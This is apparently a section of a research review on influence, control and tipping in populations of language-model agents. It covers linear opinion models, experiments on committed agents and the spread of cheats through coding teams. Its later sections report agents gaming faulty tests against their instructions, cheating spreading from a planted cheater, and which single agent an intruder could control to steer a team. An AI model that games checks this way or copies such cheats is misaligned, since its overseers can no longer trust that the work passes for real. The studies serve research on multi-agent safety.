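Full control is much harder to calculate if the weights change. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) looked for such changes in 73,080 exchanges with eight models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. In each exchange, Dhayalkar gave the model a factual claim, a confidence level it had supposedly already stated and, except in control runs, another participant's confidence level. Dhayalkar then calculated the model's new confidence from the probabilities it gave to each possible answer.

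When the two levels of confidence differed by at least 30 percentage points, between 5 and 24 per cent of updates moved away from the other participant, depending on the language model. Neither the DeGroot nor the Friedkin-Johnsen model allows negative weights, so Dhayalkar concludes that linear models of this kind have the wrong form.

This doesn't follow for the driver calculation, which allows links of any non-zero strength, including negative ones. Nor does a move away from the other participant prove that the weight is negative. Suppose an agent is at 0.5, gives the other participant's 0.8 a weight of 0.2, and has a pull of 0.3 towards its own opinion of 0.1. Its next opinion is

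0.5 + 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.5) + 0.3 × (0.1 − 0.5) = 0.44

The agent has moved away from the other participant even though the weight is positive. The control runs showed that the models do drift when they hear from nobody. In another test, Dhayalkar found that 22 to 68 per cent of updates landed outside the range between the two stated opinions, but in seven of the eight models only 4 to 13 per cent both left that range and went against the model's own drift. A constant pull therefore probably explains many, but not all, of the apparent failures.

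Wording is a more serious problem. Dhayalkar fitted a rule to each model's answers and used it to simulate populations of 10,000 agents. For one model with 3 billion parameters, with the same networks and starting opinions, the average final confidence was 0.61 when the agents stated their views hesitantly and 0.30 when they stated them assertively. The strength of a link therefore depends on wording, so no fixed matrix A describes the fleet and Kalman's test doesn't apply.

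The true number of drivers may then be lower than the calculated one. Suppose two workers start at 0, remember their states perfectly and read only the coordinator. An assertive message moves the first worker by 0.4 times the message's value and the second by 0.2 times, while a hesitant one moves both by 0.2 times. If the coordinator sends an assertive 5 and then a hesitant −5, the first worker ends up at 1 and the second at 0. With only one of the two wordings, the coordinator could not steer the workers independently. This requires workers that react differently to wording, so it would not work on identical copies.

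Dhayalkar also found that connectivity, measured by how quickly opinions should mix in a network, explained almost none of the variation in the populations' final averages. In experiments with 12 real agents, changing the network moved their final confidence in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. Even making 10 per cent of the simulated agents committed moved the average by no more than 0.15.

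But the DeGroot model also predicts that when influence is equal in both directions, the average opinion stays at its starting value in any network, and connectivity affects only how fast the agents agree. Dhayalkar's result shows that the choice of model matters far more than the network for where an undisturbed population ends up, but not whether the network matters to someone who sends separate signals to chosen agents.

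### When several agents agree

In a linear rule, the effects of different neighbours add up. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, 2026) tested this on models from five leading developers. Yang first varied the opinion that a single neighbour stated, on a scale from 0 to 100, and measured how far the agent followed. For every 10-point change, Claude Opus 4.8 moved by 1.5 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro by 4.3, with the other three models in between. Yang also gave two of the models the number from an impersonal source instead of another agent, and they moved by about the same amount.

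These measurements were a poor guide to behaviour in groups. DeepSeek still moved by 2.7 points for every 10 when a single neighbour gave its opinion as a written argument, but it barely moved when a whole group argued against its position in writing. The Claude and GPT models, which had followed a single neighbour's number least, gave way to the group. In six-agent discussions, agents running either of these models came close to agreement, while agents running DeepSeek, Gemini or Qwen stayed far apart.

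Yang proves that this reversal can't happen under any rule that adds up or averages neighbours' influence without letting them repel the agent. Across 15 models, those that followed one neighbour more tended to follow a group less, but a pattern this strong would appear by chance about 7 per cent of the time, so the evidence is only suggestive. If it holds up, an operator can't build the matrix A by testing agents in pairs. One agent's influence on another would depend on whether others agree with it, which is closer to the group links of a hypergraph.

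An experiment with committed agents supports the same conclusion. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026) connected each of 50 agents running Llama 3.2 to all the others and fixed the opinions of up to ten at +2 on a scale from −2 to +2. The other agents started between −1 and 1 and could move by at most one point per round. With ten fixed agents, the others moved up by 1.5 to 1.9 points over ten rounds, depending on the topic. A simulation of the Friedkin-Johnsen model with g = 0.5 gave a shift of only 0.47 points.

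A lower g would bring the model closer, but no single value fits. The clearest test is AI safety regulation, because the agents hardly drifted on that topic without fixed agents, while on the other three they moved up by 0.7 to 0.8 points. On AI safety regulation, two fixed agents moved the others by 0.25 points, which corresponds to g = 0.22 in the formula for committed agents. Ten fixed agents moved them by 1.49 points, or g = 0.06. The agents behaved as if they became less stubborn as more of the others agreed.

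In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025), two political groups moved towards neutrality on nuclear energy under both the Friedkin-Johnsen model and a simulation with language-model agents. The agents' shift was sharper, which is another sign that they don't move as smoothly as the linear models.

### Influence that fades during a discussion

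Weights can also change over time. In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) studied conversations between pairs of agents on 12 topics, using six language models. They fitted a rule in which an agent's opinion moves towards the other agent's opinion and towards the language model's usual opinion on the topic, with both effects fading exponentially. In most of the models, both effects had largely faded after a few exchanges.

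This would not raise the driver count as long as the weights never reach zero, but it would limit the time the controller has to act. Suppose every link in the earlier chain of six agents without memory were multiplied by e^(−1/2) after each round. A message sent down the chain in the first round would cross a weaker link at each step, so its effect on the last agent would be e^(−5), or 0.7 per cent, of its effect with constant links. Moving the last agent by one unit would then take an input of about 61,000 instead of 412.

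Agents that were less certain of their opinions changed them less predictably. Uncertain agents would therefore be the hardest for a controller to set to a precise state, even if they were easy to influence.

### Why the experiments disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure success. Abedini and colleagues predicted the agents' beliefs, whereas Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, predicted how those beliefs changed from one round to the next, which is a much harder test. If an agent's confidence in an answer stays between 89 and 91 per cent, a rule that predicts no change will get its beliefs almost exactly right but explain none of the changes. Abedini and colleagues say that discussions usually settle in fewer than ten rounds, so predicting no change after round 7 might have worked nearly as well as their model.

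Pokharel and Dantu had teams of three agents diagnose diseases over five rounds. On runs not used for fitting, the Friedkin-Johnsen model explained only 4 to 12 per cent of the variation in the changes between rounds. Adding a constant pull towards a hidden opinion, inferred from each agent's behaviour, raised this to 44 per cent for Llama 3.1, the best result from a linear rule. The added pull didn't help on average for Qwen3, and it made the predictions much worse for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI.

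How an experiment sets the agents' starting opinions also affects what it can show. In Abedini and colleagues' experiments, the agents other than the attacker began with their own answers to the question, so stubbornness about a starting opinion looks almost the same as a pull towards the language model's own opinion. Yazici, Probine and their colleagues separated the two effects by assigning the starting opinions, and found that the language model's own opinion mattered much more. Yang also found that starting opinions had little lasting influence. In the models that changed their minds in group discussions, an agent's next opinion depended on its current one and hardly at all on its first.

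Instructions can make agents look more linear than they would otherwise be. Yazici and colleagues told their agents how much weight to give their own opinions. Without these instructions, final disagreement doubled. Abedini and colleagues used prompts to set how readily agents changed their minds. Pokharel and Dantu report that *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) also found behaviour largely consistent with the Friedkin-Johnsen model, but its agents kept their initial opinions throughout the discussion.

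Prompts may also explain why agents running Llama 3.1 almost ignored their neighbours in Probine and colleagues' experiments, while agents running Llama 3.2 moved most of the way to a fixed minority's opinion in Berjawi and colleagues' experiments. Probine and colleagues reminded each agent of its assigned opinion and showed it a small sample of posts. Berjawi and colleagues showed each agent the opinions and arguments of all 49 others and invited it to reconsider. The Llama versions also differed, and no experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

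Models also differ in how they update. In Brockers and colleagues' conversations, the language model's own opinion had the largest effect in most models, but the other agent's opinion tended to matter more in GPT-4o-mini and Grok. These two models changed their opinions least overall, so the other agent did not necessarily have much influence on them.

The type of question explains less than one might expect. Yang found that groups settled close to their starting average on debatable questions, and that some models returned to the accepted answer on settled facts, such as whether the Earth is flat. Yet Yazici and colleagues found a strong pull on debatable topics. Yang's discussions lasted only a few rounds, so a pull of 3 per cent per round would hardly show.

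An operator who wants to use a driver count should therefore test the fleet's own agents, with their usual prompts and messages. The operator could change one agent's message, then another's, then both, and measure how a third agent responds each time. If its response to both changes is the sum of its responses to each, and rewording the messages makes little difference, a fixed matrix A describes the agents reasonably well over the range tested. If not, the operator can still measure how far committed agents shift the average, but the number of drivers needed for full control would mean little.

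## How many committed agents tip a population, and where they must sit

The share of committed agents needed to tip a population of language-model agents, called the critical fraction, has ranged from a single agent to nearly the whole population.

### The naming game

Most of these measurements use the naming game, an experiment about how groups come to share a word. The experimenter picks two agents at random, and each names a word from a short list without seeing the other's choice. In the version in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), both agents gain 100 points if their words match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent remembers its last five interactions. The prompt doesn't mention a wider population, so agents have a reason to match their next partner but not to seek general agreement. Even so, populations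 of 24 agents settled on a single word, in most models within 15 rounds of 24 interactions each.

Agents copy one another quickly. When Flint Ashery and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 a choice of two words, an agent repeated its word 99.4 per cent of the time if its first interaction succeeded, and switched words 97.3 per cent of the time after a failure.

One study tested how firmly a population holds a convention by filling every agent's memory with one of two words, then adding committed agents that always said the other. The population counted as flipped when 95 per cent of recent interactions succeeded. The committed share needed ranged from 2 per cent (one agent among 48 running Llama 3) to 67 per cent (16 among 24 running Llama 2). In similar experiments with people, the critical fraction was about 25 per cent.

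The number of committed agents needed also depends on which word they must overturn. Populations that start with empty memories settle on one of the two words more often than on the other, even when individual agents have no initial preference. Flint Ashery and colleagues call the more successful word strong and the other weak. Overturning the strong word takes more committed agents, and with Llama 3.1, populations abandoned the weak word without any.

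Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a similar test with ten words and 24 agents. Of the nine models that formed a convention and went through the test, two tipped when 20 per cent of the agents were committed, two at 30 per cent and three at 40 per cent. The other two did not tip at any share tested, up to 40 per cent. Many of these conventions formed partly because all the agents favoured the same names from the start, so committed agents may have had to overcome the model's own preference as well as the group's.

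### From language models to tables of probabilities

Running a language model for every interaction is too expensive for large populations. But when agents choose between two words, each interaction has only four possible outcomes, so a memory of up to five interactions has 1,365 possible states. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) recorded how likely each of four models was to say each word in each state. Simulated agents that sampled words from these probabilities behaved much like agents running the models.

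The tables also help explain why some conventions are fragile. Flint and colleagues calculated what happens in a very large population when a few agents deviate from an agreed word. For most combinations of model and word pair, agreement on the strong word was stable, but agreement on the weak word was stable only in some cases. When agreement is unstable, committed agents only have to start a deviation, which then grows by itself.

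### Hubs, random agents and agents with few links

Passaro and colleagues used these tables to measure critical fractions on networks of 10,000 agents, where agents interacted only with their neighbours. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4 on eleven pairs of words, such as "young" and "old", and checked whether each word could displace the other. They ran 200 simulations for each share of committed agents.

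They compared three choices of committed agents: the agents with the most links, random agents, and the agents with the fewest links. In the more uneven of the two networks used for this comparison, every agent had at least four neighbours and the largest hubs had about 100. The other network had few large hubs. The last column of the table is calculated from how links are distributed in these networks. Each link has two ends, so an agent with 50 neighbours holds 50 link ends.

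| Network | Placement | Median critical fraction | Share of link ends held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | hubs | 2.6% | 16% |
| Uneven | random | 16.0% | 16% |
| Uneven | fewest links | 34.9% | 17% |
| More even | hubs | 6.4% | 13% |
| More even | random | 12.8% | 13% |
| More even | fewest links | 15.4% | 13% |

In the uneven network, tipping the population takes about 260 hubs, 1,600 random agents or 3,490 agents with few links. Yet all three groups hold about the same share of link ends, and the same is true in the more even network. This share is roughly the chance that an ordinary agent's next partner is committed. Placement therefore seems to matter mainly because it determines how many conversations the committed agents take part in.

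The medians match, but individual conventions can differ. For one of QwQ's conventions in the uneven network, the critical fractions were 7.0, 21.8 and 39.0 per cent, which correspond to about 29, 22 and 19 per cent of the link ends. Tipping the population through hubs still required the fewest committed agents, but more than the hubs' number of links would suggest. An operator could use the share of link ends as a first estimate of how exposed a fleet is, and then test particular conventions.

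Passaro and colleagues also compared a population where any two agents could meet with a network where each agent had four neighbours. They placed the committed agents at random in both. The table gives the median critical fractions for overturning strong and weak words.

| Model | Anyone can meet: strong word | Anyone can meet: weak word | Four neighbours: strong word | Four neighbours: weak word |
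|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.7% | 0.2% | 30.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 10.2% | 12.2% | 5.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 43.5% | 23.0% | 42.2% | 7.0% |
| Phi-4 | 28.8% | 26.2% | 12.8% | 10.2% |

For GPT-4o and Phi-4, populations were easier to tip when each agent had only four neighbours. A likely reason is that committed agents cluster by chance. If 12.8 per cent of agents are committed, about 8 per cent of agents have at least two committed neighbours out of four, so they hear the new word in at least half their conversations. They may switch early and then influence their other neighbours. In a population where anyone can meet, every agent hears the new word equally often. With Llama's strong words, populations were harder to tip when each agent had only four neighbours, so an operator can't assume that a sparse network is always more vulnerable.

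### Conventions that fall at once or never fall

The medians do not show the extreme cases. Among Llama's weak words in the networks with hubs, between 1 and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 were enough to overturn six of the nine conventions that held without interference. The other two weak words collapsed without any committed agents, as some had in the smaller experiments.

At the other extreme, 27 combinations of model, words, network and placement needed at least 95 per cent of agents to be committed. In seven of these, all of which placed the committed agents where links were fewest, the convention held until every agent was committed. The same pair of words can produce both extremes. When any two QwQ agents could meet, switching the convention between "young" and "old" required 99.2 per cent of the population to be committed in one direction and 0.3 per cent, or about 30 agents,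 in the other.

The 99.2 per cent figure may not represent tipping. Passaro and colleagues say that a population has reached consensus when more than 98 per cent of recent interactions succeed. If they judged flips the same way, committed agents could meet the criterion by themselves, even if the few ordinary agents never changed their word, because two randomly chosen agents would both be committed in 0.992² = 98.4 per cent of interactions.

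An agent that keeps using its word when almost every partner rejects it may be reinforcing its own past choices, because they stay in its memory. For attractor control, the override theorem requires the controller to override every agent that reinforces itself this way. That would explain why some conventions held until no agents were left to persuade.

For most of the other conventions, the theorem requires overriding more agents than necessary. In a network where everyone has four neighbours and influence runs both ways, it requires overriding an agent in every linked pair, which means at least half of the population. But committed agents placed at random usually tipped such a network when they made up less than half of the population, and often far less.

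### Why good drivers and good committed agents differ

The linear theory tends to choose drivers with few links, but tipping takes the fewest committed agents when they are hubs. These results are compatible because full control requires drivers that let the controller give every agent a different state, while tipping only requires the committed agents to bring everyone to the same state.

The coordinator that exchanges messages with 100 workers can influence many agents at once, which helps to make them agree but not to make them differ. Without memory, it is never a driver for full control. In the naming game, however, one committed coordinator would be enough to tip the fleet if the workers adopt a word that they hear in every interaction. A committed worker would take part in only one in 100 of the coordinator's conversations.

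In the networks that Passaro and colleagues used, the linear theory doesn't even favour agents with few links. Every agent has at least four neighbours and influence runs both ways, and random networks this well connected typically need only one driver, which can be any agent. But the choice of agents changed the median effort needed to tip these networks up to thirteenfold. An operator deciding which agents to protect therefore couldn't use the driver calculation to identify those that could most easily overturn a convention.

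### When committed agents mainly prevent agreement

Dhayalkar's simulations, based on measured update rules, gave very different results for beliefs. Each agent held a credence, its probability that a factual claim was true. Each round, it read one random neighbour's credence and updated its own. The committed agents stayed at 0.95. Dhayalkar tried four claims, 27 networks, starting averages of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and committed shares from zero to 10 per cent, for a total of 1,620 runs per model.

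The final average moved by at most 0.15. If that average includes the committed agents, they persuaded the others even less than this figure implies. If all the other agents stay at 0.3, making 10 per cent of the population committed still raises the average by 0.065.

The clearest effect was on agreement, which Dhayalkar defined as a standard deviation below 0.12 in the agents' final credences. When 10 per cent of agents were committed, the share of runs that ended in agreement fell from 100 to 0 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, from 90.7 to 16.7 per cent for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and only from 100 to 83.3 per cent for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. Dhayalkar concludes that committed agents fragment a population rather than capture it.

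Some of this fragmentation could come from the way Dhayalkar measured it. Suppose the ordinary 90 per cent of agents all settle on a credence of 0.5 while the committed 10 per cent stay at 0.95. The standard deviation of the whole population is then 0.135, which is too high for the run to count as agreement. This can't explain every case. Llama's populations kept high credences in true claims, close to those of the committed agents, yet no run with 10 per cent committed agents ended in agreement. The ordinary agents in those runs must have disagreed with each other.

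A gradual model of influence predicts roughly the same small shift in the average. In the Friedkin-Johnsen formula for committed agents, if 10 per cent of agents are committed and the others have a stubbornness of 0.3, the others would move 19 per cent of the way to the committed agents' position. If they started at 0.5, they would shift by about 0.09.

### Why the results look so different

The gap is partly due to the share of agents that were committed. Dhayalkar tested no more than 10 per cent. In populations where any two agents could meet, Passaro and colleagues found median critical fractions above 10 per cent in seven of the eight combinations of model and strong or weak word, so 10 per cent would have failed to tip most of their conventions too. Dhayalkar also didn't vary the placement of the committed agents, although some of the networks had hubs.

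A larger share might still not have tipped Dhayalkar's populations, because tipping requires two states that can each sustain themselves. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured when this happens. They showed agents the current opinions of everyone else and asked them to choose between two positions. Across nine models and 100 pairs of positions, the probability of choosing the first position nearly always fitted

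P = ½ · [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

Here m is the average opinion, from −1 if everyone holds the second position to 1 if everyone holds the first. β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h is the model's own bias. A large population can settle in either of two states only if β is above 1 and the bias is small enough. With β = 2, h must be between about −0.27 and 0.27.

Suppose β is 2, the model has no bias, and nearly everyone holds the old position. If 15 per cent of agents are committed to a new one, this formula predicts that only about 12 per cent of the others will hold it too. At 16 per cent committed, the old majority collapses and about 98 per cent of the others adopt the new position. A bias of 0.1 towards the new position lowers the critical fraction from 16 to about 10 per cent, and an equal bias against it raises the fraction to 22 per cent. This resembles the difference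 between weak and strong words. With β = 0.5 and no bias, the population always settles at an even split, and 10 per cent committed agents would raise the new position's share among the others only from 50 to about 55 per cent.

De Marzo and colleagues saw both lasting and temporary shifts in groups of 50 agents running Gemma 3 27B. For a pair of positions about gender, adding 35 committed agents moved the group to the opposite position, and it stayed there after the committed agents left. For a pair about energy sources, even 225 committed agents moved the group only while they were present.

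The table compares the features of the three designs that could affect whether a population tips.

| | Passaro and colleagues | Dhayalkar | De Marzo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent's position | one of two words | credence from 0 to 1 | one of two opinions |
| Reward for matching | yes | no | no |
| Information before each update | last five interactions | own credence and one neighbour's | everyone's current opinion |
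| Starting state | full agreement | a range of credences | full range of majorities |
| Placement of committed agents | varied | not varied | irrelevant, as everyone sees everyone |

The reward for matching can't be the whole explanation, because De Marzo and colleagues' groups tipped without one. Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, did reward agents for matching, but committed agents caused a gradual shift that largely reversed once the committed agents were gone.

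The information agents receive is a more likely cause. Someone who remembers five interactions, or sees every opinion, can respond to a majority. Dhayalkar's agents saw one neighbour at a time, so the direct effect of the committed agents grew only in proportion to how often the others met them. Credences also allow compromise, whereas an agent in the naming game must say one word or the other.

Model bias probably also contributed. Most of the claims Dhayalkar used had accepted answers, and the models often drifted towards their own answers whatever the population started with. In De Marzo and colleagues' terms, a large bias leaves only one state where the population can settle. Dhayalkar's populations also began with a range of credences, so there was no established agreement to overturn. Dhayalkar's models were smaller too, although De Marzo and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B could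 also resist being moved to a second state on the gender question.

Run length matters in principle, so a critical fraction means little without a time limit. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) simulated simple agents that copy the local majority, along with committed agents that move around the network. In many of its settings, the committed minority always won if the simulation ran long enough.

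But time alone probably doesn't explain Dhayalkar's result. The runs lasted 30 rounds, and each agent updated once per round. Flint Ashery and colleagues also allowed 30 rounds in most of their tests, with about 60 interactions per agent, and many of their populations tipped. Longer runs might have changed the result for models that update slowly, but they couldn't have created a second resting state where none existed.

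No experiment has changed these features one at a time. A useful test would give the same agents the same two positions and vary only whether they see one neighbour or several. If the population tipped suddenly when agents saw several neighbours but shifted only gradually when they saw one, the amount of information would be the main cause.

### Reaching a convention through a third one

These critical fractions mostly describe a choice between two conventions. Passaro and colleagues, citing *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), note that when there are more than two, a population may also move between conventions by an indirect route, which changes the number of committed agents needed.

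Suppose it takes 30 per cent committed agents to move a population directly from convention A to convention C, but only 8 per cent to move it from A to B and 12 per cent from B to C. If the same agents can promote B first and then C, 12 per cent is enough to move the population from A to C. These numbers are invented, but the large differences between strong and weak words make such shortcuts plausible.

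The number of committed agents needed to tip a population directly to a particular convention may overstate how secure the current one is, because tipping it through an intermediate convention may take fewer. A defender would need to test each alternative to the current convention, even those that seem harmless, and then test where the population could be tipped from there.

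## Whether one agent can steer a team that does real work

The committed agents in the previous section only had to repeat a word. Agents that write software together also influence one another through code, plans and shared files, and the person steering them usually cares about the finished product. Recent experiments show that changing one agent in such a team can change what many others do, but none included a search for the smallest set of agents that can steer the team.

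### One cheat in a shared record

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test. The test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Agents had instructions not to write code around a test and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for instance by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

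Agents in a team could open a record of their teammates' submissions. When the record showed a cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent of agents cheated too, compared with 4 per cent when it showed only honest work. The agents ran GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model that cheated in 7 per cent of cases when working alone. Vaid also varied the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
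|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The first cheat had most of the effect. Luna's high starting figure probably comes from a sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 when Vaid removed it from a team's instructions. An operator can therefore change how often a fleet cheats by editing a sentence that every agent reads, without choosing any particular agent.

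Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

In these experiments, Vaid controlled an example, usually from one planted teammate. The experiments measured how the example affected agents that read it directly, but not how far it would spread beyond them.

### A cheater among 256 agents

To measure that, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw what its six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. In the clustered networks, agents sat on a wraparound triangular grid, so an agent's neighbours were often neighbours of one another. In the others, Vaid reshuffled the links at random. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents always submitted honest code, and the other 191 could do either.

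On the first of two problems, the share of free agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest.

The planted cheater can't have caused all the cheating. About 21 agents (11% of 191) cheated, but only six could have seen the planted cheat by then. The others must have cheated on their own or copied someone else. On the grid, a chain of copying from the planted cheater can reach at most 60 agents in four rounds. If the honest agents were evenly spread, about 45 of those 60 would be free agents, yet around 50 cheated in the last round.

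The planted honest agents may have contributed to the cheating. In a separate experiment, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates whose code failed the faulty test, while almost none cheated when the record was empty. Vaid therefore controlled 65 agents rather than one. Every network also had a planted cheater, so Vaid did not directly measure how much cheating would have happened without one.

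Cheating reached 34 per cent in the random networks and 26 per cent in the clustered ones. The reported numbers of agents imply that this comparison used only four networks, and Vaid says the design had little power to detect a difference. Four steps are enough to reach nearly every agent in a random network, so distance alone doesn't explain why most agents stayed honest.

On the second problem, none of the 3,055 submissions involved cheating, although the networks again contained a planted cheater. No calculation based on wiring alone could have predicted this difference between the problems. Communication also affected cheating on the first problem. When the 64 honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12 per cent of free agents cheated in the last round, compared with 30 per cent without the warnings.

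The experiment shifted average behavior without tipping the population. When it ended, cheating was still rising, but more than two-thirds of free agents still followed the rule.

The effect also depended on memory. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. Restarting agents between tasks might therefore undo much of the spread.

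### Whether to control a colleague or a planner

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small open models until they learned to trick the program that graded their code, then paired them with ordinary models. They also derived a condition for a small share of cheats to grow as agents learn from earlier submissions:

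R = k · θ / u

Here k is the number of earlier submissions each agent sees, θ is the chance that an agent copies the trick when exactly one of those submissions contains it, and u is the chance that an agent solves the task when none of them contains it. Cheats become more common if R is above 1 and less common if it is below 1. With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, R is 1.25 for agents that solve 40 per cent of tasks, but 0.625 for agents that solve 80 per cent, because their additional honest solutions make cheats a smaller share of submissions.

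If R is above 1, a single cheater may be enough. The formula assumes that agents see a random sample of everyone's work, so it can't show where to place the cheater. It does show that the number of cheaters needed can depend on the model and the difficulty of the task, which are not part of the wiring.

Hu and colleagues also compared two ways a cheating model could pass the trick on to a coder. In one, the coder saw ten examples of code the cheating model had written for other tasks. In the other, the cheating model acted as planner and told the coder how to solve the task. The table shows how often the coder's first attempt cheated.

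| Coder | After ten examples | After a cheating model's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85% | 6% |

With an honest planner, none of these coders cheated on the first attempt. The best single agent for an intruder to control therefore depends on how the others respond to examples and instructions. In a team of Llama coders it would be the planner, but in a team running Claude Opus 4.7 it would be one of the coders.

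A cheating agent can also gain influence. Several coordinators that Hu and colleagues tested gave more tasks to a cheating coder than to an honest version of the same model.

### A safety lead among eight coders

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams could behave less ethically than a single agent running the same model. In a follow-up, *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues tried to improve a team's conduct.

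The software team had one manager and eight coders. The manager divided the work, and the coders shared files but had no direct links to one another. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its safety score was the share of sepsis cases it caught. The other task was to build a news recommender, whose safety score was the share of its top 50 articles that were not misinformation. Each task also had a business goal that the team couldn't meet while also meeting the safety goal.

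Srinivasan and colleagues ran each version of the team about 30 times with each of five Claude models. The table shows the average gain in safety score over the unmodified team, in percentage points.

| Change | Sepsis | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

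The gains from group chat on the sepsis task and from the safety lead on the recommender task are uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help on either task. Adding a safety lead raised the sepsis score by 79 points with Mythos Preview but made almost no difference with Opus 4.1.

In the sepsis task, the lead made it more likely that someone would test the whole program, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. These behaviours statistically accounted for 76 per cent of the lead's benefit but only 6 per cent of the document's. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the document instead made coders more cautious in their own parts of the work.

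The researchers made both changes by instructing the manager, telling it either to put one coder in charge of safety or to write a safety document for all eight. This achieved more than telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system, which did not close the gap between the team and a single agent on sepsis.

But the instructions differed, so this doesn't show that the manager is the best place to intervene. Appointing a lead also changes the interaction network by giving the lead authority to rewrite any coder's files. In the linear theory, that changes the links in A as well as the outside inputs in B. When the researchers instead made the manager responsible for safety problems that coders reported, the gap remained, but the manager couldn't edit files itself.

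The same approach also helped teams write consulting proposals. In teams of 11 or 12 Opus 4.1 agents, an independent ethics lead raised the ethics score above that of a single agent. The goal in all these tasks was to improve the team's output, not to set each agent's state.

### Moving the same change to another agent

To show that a set of agents is the smallest that can steer a team, a researcher has to show that every smaller set fails. Neither Vaid nor Srinivasan and colleagues tested this, and neither applied the same change at different positions in the team.

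Their networks would also have made it hard to compare ways of choosing agents. On Vaid's grid, every position has the same links. Matching requires one driver, which can be any agent, so choosing by matching, by number of links or at random would be equivalent. A feedback vertex set would contain at least 171 of the 256 agents. In the manager's team, if one ignores the shared files and the agents' memory, matching selects seven of the eight coders. But choosing by number of links and choosing by feedback loops would both select the manager, so a test couldn't distinguish those two methods.

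Passaro and colleagues varied the placement of agents in the naming game. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) did the same with questions that had right answers, in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*. They linked one stronger agent and six weaker ones in a star. On a safety task, the group was right in 90 per cent of rounds with the stronger agent at the centre and 10 per cent with it at the edge. On mathematics, the figures were 90 and 80 per cent. Each task had only ten questions, so the small difference in mathematics may be due to chance.

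Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested a task in which neighbouring agents had to choose different colours. With the same mixture of strong and weak agents, placing the strong ones at the centre reduced conflicts by 1.5 in networks of 8 agents and by 10.6 in networks of 50. Central agents can therefore help others choose different colours. However, any colouring without conflicts counted as a success, but full control would require the controller to produce a particular colouring.

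A fair comparison must also account for cost. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested teams in which one agent planned and another carried out the plan. The second agent typically cost six times as much per task, so upgrading it can cost far more than upgrading the planner. The paper compared each mixed team with a combination of single-model teams that had the same average cost. On software repairs, the team with GPT-5.4 as planner and MiniMax M2.7 carrying out the plan scored 44 points above this baseline, but it scored 8 points below with the roles reversed.

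*OptAgent* (2026), a study of agents that manage buildings, tested 25 pairings and found that accuracy depended mainly on the coordinator's model. Jiang and colleagues found that the planner mattered more on some tasks and the agent carrying out the plan mattered more on others, so an operator can't assume the coordinator is always the best agent to change.

### A test that could find the smallest set

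A better test would use a fleet where different methods choose different agents. Suppose a writer and an editor correct each other's drafts. The editor sends the result to a dispatcher, which sends it to eight translators that never reply. If all 11 agents have equal memory, or none, the methods give these sets:

| Method | Agents chosen |
|---|---|
| Matching | the writer and any seven translators |
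| Feedback loops | the writer or the editor |
| Number of links | the dispatcher |
| Random choice | any agents |

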